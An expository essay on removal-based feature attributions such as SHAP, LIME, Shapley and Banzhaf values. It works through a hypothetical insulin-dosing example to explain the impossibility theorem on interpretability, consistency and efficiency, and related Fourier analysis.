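# Impossibility results for removal-based and feature-attribution explanations: which axioms can hold together

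## How removing features produces an explanation

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a number that measures how much the feature raised or lowered that output. A feature may be a patient's age, a word in a film review or a patch of an image. People want attributions because many models are too complicated to read, and a deep neural network's prediction comes without a recognisable reason. SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used attribution methods, calculate their numbers by removing features from the input, running the model again and recording what changes. Researchers call explanations built this way removal-based.

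Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. There is usually no known correct explanation to settle such a disagreement, so theorists write down properties that a good explanation ought to have, called axioms, and work out which of them can hold together. Some of the results are impossibility theorems. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the class of understandable functions is fixed in advance, an explanation from that class cannot in general stay the same for every pattern of removed features and also match the model's output at every pattern. The theorem concerns the table of outputs from which SHAP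 and LIME compute their numbers, which most users of these methods never see.

### The table behind the explanation

Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to help treat a diabetic patient. The patient's tests show three positive signals, A, B and C. The system recommends 4 units of insulin and explains this by giving A, B and C weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor then asks what it would recommend for a patient with A and B but not C. Because the model is highly non-linear, it recommends 3 units rather than the roughly 2 one would expect from those weights. The system explains the new figure by giving A and B weights of 1.5 each.

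A removal method needs more outputs than the two in the story. With three features there are eight ways of keeping some and removing the rest, and here is a full set of outputs that fits:

| Features kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of insulin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

The story, the outputs of 4 and 3 units, and both sets of weights come from Zhang and colleagues. The other six values are invented so that the Shapley value, a standard method described below, yields exactly those weights, though other values would have worked too.

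A table like this is a set function, written v. It takes a set S of features to keep and returns v(S), the model's output when only those features remain. For example, v(A, B) = 3 and v(C) = 3. Each of the n features is either kept or removed, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ possible sets, and v has one value for each.

The set function describes exactly what a removal method has to work with, even when features take real values and the model responds to them in complicated ways. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because the method holds the input x fixed and either keeps or removes each feature. If a patient's blood glucose is 11.3, the method keeps or removes that reading, but doesn't test how the network would respond to a slightly higher one. A fixed input with n features therefore has exactly 2ⁿ outcomes to consider, one for each set of features kept, however many values each feature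 could have taken. If the method replaces removed features with random values, the outcome for each set is the average over those values, which is still one number.

Each patient has a separate set of 2ⁿ values. If two models share the same values for this patient, a method that computes its explanation from v must explain them identically here, even if they behave quite differently on other patients.

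### Three choices that define a method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they observe while features are missing, and how they summarise the result. These three choices are independent of one another, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

Most models cannot run on a partial input, so removing a feature means replacing its value. The replacement, whether a single value or a distribution of values, is called the baseline. The simplest rule uses a fixed default, such as zero or a grey pixel, so that v(S) = f(x_S, r), where f is the model, x_S is the kept part of the input and r is the default values for the rest. The marginal rule averages the model's output over values of the missing features drawn from the data, regardless of the kept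 values. The conditional rule averages only over values that occur together with the kept ones, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and a method removes the weight of a man who is 195 cm tall. The marginal rule pairs his height with every weight in the data, including those of any small children. The conditional rule uses the weights of people about as tall as he is. Sarpong and Commey list the fixed default, the marginal rule and the conditional rule as the three standard forms of the value function, and note that the marginal and conditional rules agree only when the features are independent. Researchers still disagree about which rule is right. Some less common methods train a separate model for every subset of features, and one called FIDO-CA uses a generative model to fill in the missing part of an image.

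Covert and colleagues argue that two of the techniques in use do not fully remove features. Blurring part of an image leaves large smooth objects, such as mountains, visible. The version of LIME for tabular data replaces a removed discrete feature with a value drawn from all the values except the original one, so the replacement still depends on the original value. For a single fixed input, the set function is still defined, with one number v(S) for each set S, but v(S) is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the features in S.

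The analyst must also choose which behaviour v records. Most methods record the prediction for one input, as in the insulin table. Others set v(S) to minus the model's error relative to the correct answer y, so a feature scores well for making the prediction more accurate rather than higher. Averaging that error over a dataset gives a global explanation, which describes the model's overall performance rather than its prediction for a single patient.

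The last step is to reduce the 2ⁿ numbers to something a person can read. The simplest summary removes one feature at a time from the full input and records the drop, aᵢ = v(all) − v(all but i). In the insulin table this gives A and B 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each and C 4 − 3 = 1, which accounts for only 2 of the 4 units. Adding each feature alone to the empty input, aᵢ = v(i) − v(none), gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which add up to 6. The totals differ from 4 because the features interact. A alone is worth 1.5 units and C alone 3, but together they yield 3.5 instead of 4.5, and no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce that. Both summaries measure each feature in only one setting. The Shapley value uses all the settings, and LIME fits a simple function to many of them at once. Other methods give no scores and instead pick out a small set of features that suffices to keep the output high.

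The table shows the choices behind a few of the methods, as Covert and colleagues classify them.

| Method | How it removes features | What it observes | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets them to zero | one prediction | removes one feature (or patch) at a time |
| RISE | sets them to zero | one prediction | average output when the feature is kept |
| Permutation test | marginal rule | error over a dataset | removes one feature at a time |
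| LIME (images) | default values | one prediction | fits an additive model |
| SHAP | conditional or marginal rule | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional rule | error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| Meaningful Perturbations | blurs them | one prediction | finds a small set whose removal lowers the output |

Methods that evaluate more sets of features take more computing time. Removing features one at a time requires n + 1 entries of the table, while computing the Shapley value or LIME's additive fit exactly requires all 2ⁿ. With 50 features, that is more than a quadrillion entries, so in practice these methods use a sample of the sets.

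### The Shapley value

The most popular summary technique comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its players, given the amount v(S) that any subgroup S would have earned on its own. When the technique is used to explain a model, the players are the features and the earnings are the model's output.

Shapley's idea was to let the players arrive one by one. Each player gets whatever the total rises by on arrival, which is called the player's marginal contribution. That amount depends on who is already there, so one averages it over all possible orders of arrival. Written out, the share of player i among n players is

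φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can come in |S|! orders, and the players who come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

For the insulin model there are six orders. Take the order A, C, B. Signal A arrives first and lifts the dose from 0 to 1.5. Signal C lifts it from 1.5 to 3.5, which is 2 more, and B adds the last 0.5. The other orders go the same way:

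| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These are the weights in the doctor's first explanation. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For A, the empty set and the set {B, C} each have weight 1/3, and {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6, so A's share is 1.5/3 + 1.5/6 + 0.5/6 + 0.5/3 = 1.

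Averaging over orders is one of many ways to divide 4 units. The usual defence is that the result, the Shapley value, is the only division that satisfies a particular set of four axioms.

- Completeness: the shares add up to v(all) − v(none). Here 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 − 0. Game theorists call this axiom "efficiency", a word that Zhang and colleagues also use for an explaining function that equals the model's output at a given input.
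- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set get the same share. A and B are interchangeable in the insulin table, and each gets 1.
- Linearity: when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of the shares in the separate games. If one model computes a background dose and another a mealtime dose, signal A's share of the total dose is its share of the first plus its share of the second.
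- Zero for a null player: a player who never adds anything to any set gets nothing. A fourth test that never changed the recommended dose would get 0.

Shapley himself used only three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his version of completeness applies to every set T that contains all the players who make any difference, and it requires the shares within T to add up to v(T). If a null player is added to T, the set still qualifies and its value doesn't change. The shares must therefore add up to the same total with or without the null player, so the null player's share must be zero.

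### LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model to the complicated one near a single input. LIME first describes the input by the presence or absence of parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then generates many copies with some parts removed (a removed patch turns grey), runs the complicated model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Finally, it chooses from a class G of interpretable functions the one that best fits these weighted outputs, with a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues let G be the linear functions with at most K non-zero weights, and the weights are the explanation. They tried LIME on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism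 with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that removing patches cannot explain a model that labels an image "retro" because of its sepia tone, and that G may contain no faithful explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

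In tabular data, the presence or absence of a feature has to be defined artificially. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes how the default implementation of LIME divides each continuous feature into bins, four by default, though other implementations bin differently or not at all. Each perturbed example then becomes a string of ones and zeros, where a one means that the feature falls in the same bin as in the original input. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) points out that binning breaks the obvious link between the explanation and the model's gradient, which makes it much harder to see how the model's local behaviour affects the explanation.

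SHAP applies the Shapley value to the set function that the conditional rule defines. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the average prediction, which is the best guess when no feature is known, and use the Shapley values to account for the difference between it and the actual prediction. The explanation is an additive function, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, in which φ₀ is the average prediction and each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is not. LIME's linear explanations also have this form, but its weighted regression does not return the Shapley values with the weights its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee found that it does if each set of s features out of n gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and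 the full set, which forces g to be exact at both. In the insulin case, the six sets in between all get the weight 1/3, and the regression again gives 1, 1 and 2. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of the method, runs this regression on a sample of sets. It also replaces the conditional rule with the marginal one, which is far easier to compute and amounts to assuming that the features are independent.

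### The same model with one signal fewer

We can now use the Shapley value to answer the doctor's second question. Without C, only four entries of the insulin table matter: v(none) = 0, v(A) = 1.5, v(B) = 1.5 and v(A, B) = 3. A adds 1.5 if it comes first and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if it comes after B. The same holds for B, so each gets 1.5, as in the story.

The model is the same in both explanations, and neither contains a mistake. The weights 1, 1 and 2 add up to the 4 units for the patient with all three signals, and 1.5 and 1.5 add up to the 3 units for the patient with two. Completeness requires only that the attributions add up to the output for the features actually present. It doesn't require the remaining attributions to add up to the new output when a feature is removed. Other removals change the weights differently. With A and C present, the Shapley values are 1 and 2.5, and with C alone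 the value is 3, so C is worth 2, 2.5 or 3 units depending on which other features are present.

The doctor, though, had taken the first list as a formula in which the weights of whichever signals the patient has are added up. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the sum matches the model's recommendation for only two of the eight sets of signals, the full one and the empty one. For the other six, the sum is too low by half a unit or one unit.

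## Why an interpretable explanation cannot be both consistent and efficient

The doctor in the insulin story read the weights 1, 1 and 2 as a formula that would still work after a signal dropped out. No weights could do this for all eight sets of signals, because signal C adds less to the dose when A or B is present. Zhang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) prove a general version of this result, which they call the Impossible Trinity. The theorem's definitions matter more than its proof, which takes only a few lines. Two of its terms, "consistent" and "efficient", already had other meanings in the field.

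### The three requirements

In the theorem, an explanation is a function with the same inputs as the function it explains. The formula A + B + 2C is an example. Each letter stands for 1 if the signal is present and 0 if it is not, so the formula gives a dose for all eight sets of signals. Write f for the function that needs explaining, X for the set of its inputs, and E(f, x) for the explaining function that a method E returns for input x. For a removal-based method, X consists of the 2ⁿ patterns of kept and removed features for one patient, and f is the set function v. An earlier version of the paper, *Consistent and Truthful Interpretation with Fourier Analysis* (Zhang, He and Yuan, 2022), gives the definitions in this general form:

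- An explaining function g is interpretable if it belongs to G, a set of functions that someone has declared understandable.
- A method is consistent for f if E(f, x) is the same function for every x in X.
- An explaining function g is efficient at x if g(x) = f(x).

Efficiency and consistency are each easy to achieve separately, and the difficulty comes from requiring both. A method that returns "0 units" for every patient is consistent. For efficiency, suppose G includes the constant functions. A method could then return "4 units, whatever the signals" for the patient with all three signals, and "3 units, whatever the signals" for the patient with only A and B. Both explanations are interpretable and efficient, but useless. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) makes a similar point about explanations that only have to fit a model near one input: if the neighbourhood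 shrinks to the input itself, a simple function with no error is trivial to find.

### Other properties with the same names

Lundberg and Lee also credit SHAP with a property called consistency, but theirs compares two models, whereas the consistency in the theorem compares two inputs of one model. Their property, better called monotonicity, requires that if a model changes so that adding feature i raises the output at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the attribution of i doesn't fall. If a hospital retrained the insulin model so that C added one more unit in every combination, C's Shapley value would rise from 2 to 3, while A and B would stay at 1. SHAP always satisfies monotonicity, but it still produced the two lists of weights that confused the doctor.

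"Efficient" also has two meanings. Shapley's efficiency axiom, or completeness, concerns the sum of a list of numbers, whereas efficiency in the theorem concerns the value of a function at an input. The two requirements coincide for an additive explanation of the full input whose constant term is v(none), and Lundberg and Lee call the resulting equality local accuracy. Zhang and colleagues treat efficiency, completeness and local accuracy as names for one axiom, which causes no problem for SHAP. But a decision tree can be efficient at an input without having weights to sum, and a list of weights can be complete for the patient with A, B and C while the formula built from it is wrong for the patient with A and B.

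Consistency also differs from stability. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, study how sensitive attributions are to changes in the input or the model. A patient with a blood glucose of 11.4 has a different table of outputs from a patient with 11.3, and a stable method gives the two similar weights. But it may still change the weights when signal C drops out of either table. Consistency also rules out the small differences that stability tolerates.

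Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns what they call global consistency, where an explanation refers only to features of the input. Under "universal consistency", it could also refer to features the input lacks. For example, the explanation for a model rating "I am happy" as only moderately positive might be that the sentence doesn't contain "very". They regard this as a harder problem and leave it open.

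### The theorem and its proof

Let F be the set of models that might need explaining, and let G be a smaller set inside it. By the theorem, for every explanation method there is a model f in F for which either the method is not consistent, or its explanation is not efficient at some input.

To prove this, take any f in F that lies outside G, and suppose the method is consistent for f, so that it returns the same function g for every input. Since the method returns only interpretable functions, g belongs to G. If the method were also efficient at every input, g(x) would equal f(x) for every x in X, so g and f would be the same function. This is a contradiction, because g belongs to G and f does not. A method that is consistent for f must therefore return a g whose value differs from f(x) for at least one x in X.

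The proof works for every function f outside G, so it establishes more than the theorem, which guarantees only that the conflict arises for some f, possibly one that nobody would ever train. If f is in G, a method can return f itself and meet all three requirements, so the conflict arises for exactly the functions outside G.

The conclusion also holds no matter how the method finds its explanation, even if it inspects every parameter of the network or evaluates all 2ⁿ patterns instead of a sample.

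### The insulin model again

Let G be the class of additive functions, which SHAP uses. No additive formula is efficient everywhere, because A and C together yield less than the sum of what each yields alone. Four of the eight patterns are enough to show this: no signals, A alone, C alone, and A with C.

The table compares the model with three formulas.

| Signals present | Model | A + B + 2C | 1.5A + 1.5B + 2C | 1.5A + 1.5B + 3C − AC − BC |
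|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A, B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B, C | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

SHAP returns A + B + 2C for the patient with all three signals and 1.5A + 1.5B for the patient with only A and B. Each formula is right for its own patient, but they are different functions. The formula 1.5A + 1.5B + 2C does better overall because it is right for six of the eight patterns, the most possible for any additive formula here, but it is wrong for the patient the doctor is treating.

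The last formula includes products of two signals. The term AC equals 1 only when A and C are both present, so −AC subtracts one unit in that case. The formula is exact for all eight patterns. Without changing the model, we can let G, the set of functions that count as understandable, include functions with pairwise terms. This one explanation is then interpretable, consistent and efficient. A doctor could fairly easily read from it that C is worth 3 units by itself, and that A and B are worth 1.5 each without C but only 0.5 each with it.

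### Which two requirements each method meets

SHAP is interpretable and efficient but not consistent, because it recalculates its weights for each input so that they add up correctly. Zhang and colleagues show this with a neural network that rates film reviews. In one review, SHAP gave the word "very" a weight of 19.9 percentage points, but deleting the word lowered the network's output by only 9.1 points, from 97.8% to 88.7%, and also changed the weights of the other words.

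The original network, used as its own explanation, is consistent because it is the same function for every input, and efficient because it always matches the network's output, but nobody can read it. In the removal setting, the corresponding explanation is the full table of 2ⁿ outputs, which a person could perhaps read for three features but not for 50.

A single surrogate, meaning one simple function fitted to all the patterns, is interpretable and consistent, but it can't be efficient everywhere unless v lies in G. The formula 1.5A + 1.5B + 2C is such a surrogate.

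By the theorem, a method can meet at most two of the requirements for a function outside G, and it may meet fewer. For example, LIME's formula can change from one input to the next without being exactly right at any of them. Zhang and colleagues computed LIME's formula for the polynomial ½x₁ − ⅓x₂ + ¼x₃ − ⅕x₁x₂ + ⅙x₁x₃ − (1/7)x₂x₃, in which each variable is either 1 or −1. The formula consisted of the first three terms and gave the wrong value for all eight inputs. For a polynomial with only those three terms, LIME and SHAP both recovered the function exactly, as expected for a function already in G.

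### What the theorem assumes

The analyst has to fix G before seeing the model. Otherwise, the analyst could escape the impossibility result simply by adding f to G and declaring the network understandable. Zhang and colleagues come close to doing this in an appendix. They argue that an infinitely large language model with no training or generalisation error and perfect truthfulness would be interpretable, efficient and consistent because it would serve as its own explanation. Efficiency and consistency do follow if g = f, but interpretability follows only from their assumption that a perfectly knowledgeable and truthful model counts as interpretable. That amounts to putting f into G by definition, which doesn't make the network any easier for a person to follow.

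Fixing G in advance is hard because nobody has a list of the functions that people can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, holds that interpretability depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition is possible. Zhang and colleagues likewise let G vary from case to case. They suggest linear functions for one use and pairwise terms for another, and they would even admit a product of four features if experts already reason about that combination. The theorem still applies as long as the choice of G reflects what readers can follow. A doctor who finds that she understands the pairwise formula above has learned that G can include it, but an analyst who adds a term just to fit the network has abandoned the condition.

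G must also be smaller than the class of models, and in particular it must exclude the function being explained. Additive explanations nearly always meet this condition. An additive formula for three features has four adjustable numbers, the constant and three weights, while the table has eight entries. With 20 features, the formula has 21 adjustable numbers and the table has 1,048,576 entries, so an additive formula is very unlikely to exactly match a network that was not designed to be additive.

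The requirement of exact equality is much easier to challenge. A formula that is off by a thousandth of a unit for one pattern fails it just as a formula that is off by 3 units does, though no doctor would care about the smaller error. The theorem proves only that the formula must be wrong for at least one pattern. A separate theory deals with how large the error must be.

Exactness also depends on which output the explanation has to match. Suppose the doctor only needs to know whether the dose is at least 3.5 units. The model's answer is yes for A and C, B and C, and all three signals, and no for the other five patterns. SHAP's weights for the full patient give the sum A + B + 2C, which is at least 3 in exactly those three cases. So if G includes rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, the rule "A + B + 2C is at least 3" meets all three requirements, even though the same weights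 gave the wrong dose for six patterns.

Requiring equality for all 2ⁿ patterns may also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues concede that real applications don't need an explanation to cover every input, and they usually measure errors in a neighbourhood of the input being explained. In their tests on long film reviews, they removed whole sentences because removing several words from a sentence can leave the paragraph meaningless. It is hard to see why an explanation should have to predict the network's response to such text.

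Dropping some of the patterns can remove the conflict. The two outputs in the original story, 4 units for A, B and C and 3 units for A and B, fit the additive formula 1.5A + 1.5B + C, so they don't force an inconsistency by themselves. The other six outputs, which are invented, ruled out an additive formula. If the doctor only asks what would happen if one signal were missing from the full set, only four patterns matter, and the formula 2 + 0.5A + 0.5B + C is right for all of them. For any model with n features, an additive formula can match every pattern of this kind, because there are n + 1 such patterns and the formula has n + 1 adjustable numbers. Its weights are the drops in output from removing one feature at a time.

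The trick fails when the doctor starts from the patient with A and B and asks what happens if B is also removed. The formula then gives 2.5 units, but the model gives 1.5. So a user can have everything the theorem seems to forbid only if they ask about one change to the current patient and don't ask further what-if questions from the result.

### Is the theorem trivial?

A sceptic might say that the theorem only restates its premise. Consistency and efficiency together require a function in G that equals f, and the premise that f lies outside G already means that there is no such function.

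The proof is simple. It uses no property of additive functions, neural networks or Shapley values, and no step would surprise a reader who knows the definitions. The theorem shows that asking for both requirements everywhere means asking for a readable copy of the function f, though neither requirement looks like that when stated separately. It seems reasonable to want an explanation that gives the right dose for this patient, and equally reasonable to want one that doesn't change when the doctor asks about a missing test result.

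Part of the disagreement between SHAP and the doctor could have come from sampling error or a bad choice of weights in the regression, and researchers work on both. But the theorem shows that if the set function isn't additive, no better estimate of the Shapley values will turn them into a consistent formula that is right everywhere. The user has to give up the small class G, exactness, some of the patterns, or the wish for a single explanation.

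The Impossible Trinity does not establish how large an explanation's error must be. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves a related result that gives a lower bound. It treats eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient-based methods, as ways of fitting a function from G to the model f around an input. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance from f to G, meaning the smallest worst-case error that any function in G could achieve over all inputs. The guaranteed error is therefore zero if f belongs to G and small if f is only slightly outside it. The Impossible Trinity does not distinguish a model slightly outside G from a highly non-additive network, which seems to me the better reason for calling it weak.

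### Rudin's version of the argument

Rudin had made much the same argument four years before the theorem, in a paper urging people to stop using unreadable models for decisions about bail, parole and medical care. She wrote that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and no one would need the original. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the point. Lundberg and Lee start from the same idea, that a simple model is its own best explanation, but they go on to approximate complicated models.

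Rudin concludes that people should choose a model inside G from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, and she reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is about equally accurate. She finds that simple models often do as well as complicated ones on this sort of data, where each feature already means something. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. Choosing a model inside G is a good solution where it is possible, but it avoids the conflict by changing f, so it offers little help to someone who must explain an existing network.

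Her claim that a faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary doesn't apply to removal-based explanations. The pairwise formula above is exact, but it covers only eight variations on one patient. The next patient has different test results, so the hospital would need the network again to fill in a new table. A removal-based explanation can therefore meet all three requirements without replacing the model.

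Rudin also means more by "faithful" than equal outputs, because an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Requiring agreement on every possible input, which looked excessive for film reviews with most of their words missing, would prevent this mistake, since a function that ignores race can't equal one that responds to it. Agreement on the people in a dataset doesn't prevent it, because race and criminal history vary together in the data.

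### What removal has to do with it

The proof requires only that the model and the explanation be functions on the same set of inputs, not that features be removed. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the same contradiction without referring to features. He measures a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates it, and lets G contain every function with a program of at most k bits. If the shortest program for f is longer than k bits, no g in G can agree with f everywhere, because the program for g would then also calculate f.

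With this choice, G contains at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions, because there are only that many programs of k bits or fewer. A model that gives a yes or no for each pattern of ten binary features has a table of 1,024 entries, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. Even with k = 1,000, fewer than one in eight million of them belongs to G. However, trained networks are not tables drawn at random, and the count can't show that any particular network is outside G. There is also no general procedure for finding the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao uses that length to represent the mental effort of understanding the function, which is doubtful, since a very short program can produce behaviour that no one could follow.

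Removal determines the set of inputs, and with it the function that has to belong to G. Han and colleagues require an explanation and a model to share their inputs before one can approximate the other, and they object that LIME breaks this rule when it uses present-or-absent features to explain a model with continuous ones. The removal framework satisfies the rule by replacing the network with its set function v. The theorem then applies to v, which may be much simpler than the network. Suppose a model reads height and weight, converts each into a score using a jagged curve too complicated to describe, and adds the scores. A patient scores 2 on each, and the population average for each score is 0. Under the marginal rule, which averages over a missing feature without regard to the others, the output is 0 with both features missing, 2 with either one present and 4 with both. This set function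 is additive, and SHAP's explanation of this patient meets all three requirements.

This can fail under the conditional rule. Tall people tend to be heavier, so the patient's height alone may raise the expected weight score from 0 to 1, and his weight alone may do the same for the height score. The output is then 3 with only one feature present, whichever it is, but still 4 with both. An additive formula that fits the cases with no feature or one feature present would give 6 with both. The network and the patient are unchanged, so v is outside G only because of the new rule for filling in missing features.

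## How much accuracy a consistent explanation must give up

The minimum error of a consistent explanation depends on how far the set function is from the interpretable class. Zhang and colleagues measure this distance with Fourier analysis, which rewrites the 2ⁿ outputs as a constant, one term for each feature, and one term for each combination of two or more features. An additive explanation can reproduce only the constant and the single-feature terms.

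### The set function as a sum of parities

It helps to code a kept feature as 1 and a removed feature as −1. In the insulin example, a, b and c are the signals in this coding, and A, B and C are the same signals coded as 1 and 0, so a = 2A − 1. For each set S of features, the parity function χ_S is the product of the ±1 values of the features in S. It equals 1 if an even number of them are removed and −1 if an odd number are. Three signals have eight parity functions: 1, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc and abc.

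Every function on the 2ⁿ patterns is a weighted sum of parity functions, and there is only one way to choose the weights. The weight on χ_S, its Fourier coefficient, is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all patterns x. For signal C, this means adding the four outputs with C present (3, 3.5, 3.5 and 4), subtracting the four without it (0, 1.5, 1.5 and 3) and dividing by eight, which gives (14 − 6)/8 = 1. The coefficient of ac compares the patterns in which A and C are both present or both absent with the patterns in which only one of them is present. It is (9 − 11)/8 = −0.25. The full expansion is

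v = 2.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b + c − 0.25ac − 0.25bc.

The constant, 2.5 units, is the average dose over all eight patterns. The last two terms are the interactions.

The product of two different parity functions averages to zero over all patterns, and the square of each averages to one. When the expansion is squared and averaged, the cross terms therefore disappear, and the mean square of a function equals the sum of its squared coefficients. This is Parseval's identity, so the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) treat each squared coefficient as the function's weight on a set of variables. For the insulin model, the squared doses average 63/8 = 7.875, which is also the sum of the squared coefficients 6.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.0625 and 0.0625.

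The identity also applies to the difference between a model f and an explanation g, so their mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. The squared differences show which terms cause the error.

### Truthful explanations

Zhang and colleagues choose a set of parity functions that people can understand and call a function readable if it uses only those parities. If the set contains only the constant and the single-feature parities, the readable functions are the additive ones. Adding all the two-feature parities makes pairwise interactions readable too. The readable functions form a subspace V, so their sums and multiples are also readable.

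The truthful gap is the mean squared error of an explanation g minus the smallest mean squared error that any function in V can achieve. The unreadable terms of f add the same amount to the error of every function in V, because none of these functions has unreadable terms. The gap is therefore the sum of (f̂_S − ĝ_S)² over the readable parities, where f̂_S and ĝ_S are the coefficients of the model f and the explanation g. An explanation is truthful if its gap is zero.

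The only truthful function in V is the one with the same readable coefficients as the model. For the insulin model and additive explanations, it is 2.5 + 0.5a + 0.5b + c, or 0.5 + A + B + 2C in the original coding. Its mean squared error is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. SHAP's formula for the patient with all three signals, A + B + 2C, differs only in the constant but has a mean squared error of 0.375. Of this, 0.125 is unavoidable and the other 0.25 is the truthful gap.

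For the patient the doctor is treating, however, SHAP's formula gives the exact dose, 4 units, while the truthful formula gives 4.5. Zhang and colleagues argue that a truthful explanation conveys only true things, though not the whole truth. That is correct if one reads its weights as averages. Signal C adds 3 units on its own, 2 with A, 2 with B and 1 with both, an average of 2. A doctor who uses the truthful formula to calculate doses will get four of the eight wrong, each by half a unit.

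Every additive formula gets at least one dose wrong by half a unit or more. The formula's outputs for {A, B, C} and for no signals add up to the same total as its outputs for {A, B} and {C}, because each signal appears once in each pair. The model's outputs add up to 4 + 0 = 4 for the first pair and 3 + 3 = 6 for the second, a difference of 2 units. The sizes of the formula's four errors must therefore total at least 2 units, so at least one error is half a unit or more. The truthful formula's largest error is as small as possible, though the formula is designed only to minimise the mean squared error.

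Choosing readable terms beyond pairs takes some care. In this coding, the four-feature product that Zhang and colleagues would allow records whether an even or an odd number of the four features are missing. Experts rarely think in those terms and are more likely to care whether all four are present. That condition has a coefficient of 1/16 on each of the 16 parities of the four features, including the four products of three features, so it is still not readable when the four-feature product is the only term added to the pairs.

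### Banzhaf values and Shapley values as fitted weights

The truthful additive formula is what one gets by fitting an additive function to the set function by least squares, with all 2ⁿ patterns counting equally. Its weights are known in game theory as Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value of feature i is its average marginal contribution over all sets of other features:

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

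where the sum runs over the sets S that do not contain i. The Shapley value averages over orders of arrival instead, and so gives more weight to very small and very large sets.

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, give a short proof that the fit yields these values. They code each feature as ½ or −½, which makes the columns of the regression orthogonal. Each feature's weight then doesn't depend on the others and equals the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. For signal C, that is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. They say that earlier work by Hammer and Holzman covered only monotone functions with values 0 and 1, but Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, had already stated the result for every set function. The newer contribution of *Kernel Banzhaf* is a method for estimating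 the values from a sample of patterns. The bound on its sampling error grows with the part of v that the fit misses, so a set function far from additive needs more samples for the same accuracy.

Shapley values come from the Kernel SHAP regression, which must be exact for the empty and full sets. Covert and colleagues show that the simpler removal methods are also least-squares fits. Fitting only the full set and the sets missing one feature gives the drop from removing each feature, and fitting only the empty set and the sets with one feature gives the gain from adding each feature. Here are the formulas for the insulin model, along with the formula from the previous section that matches the most patterns.

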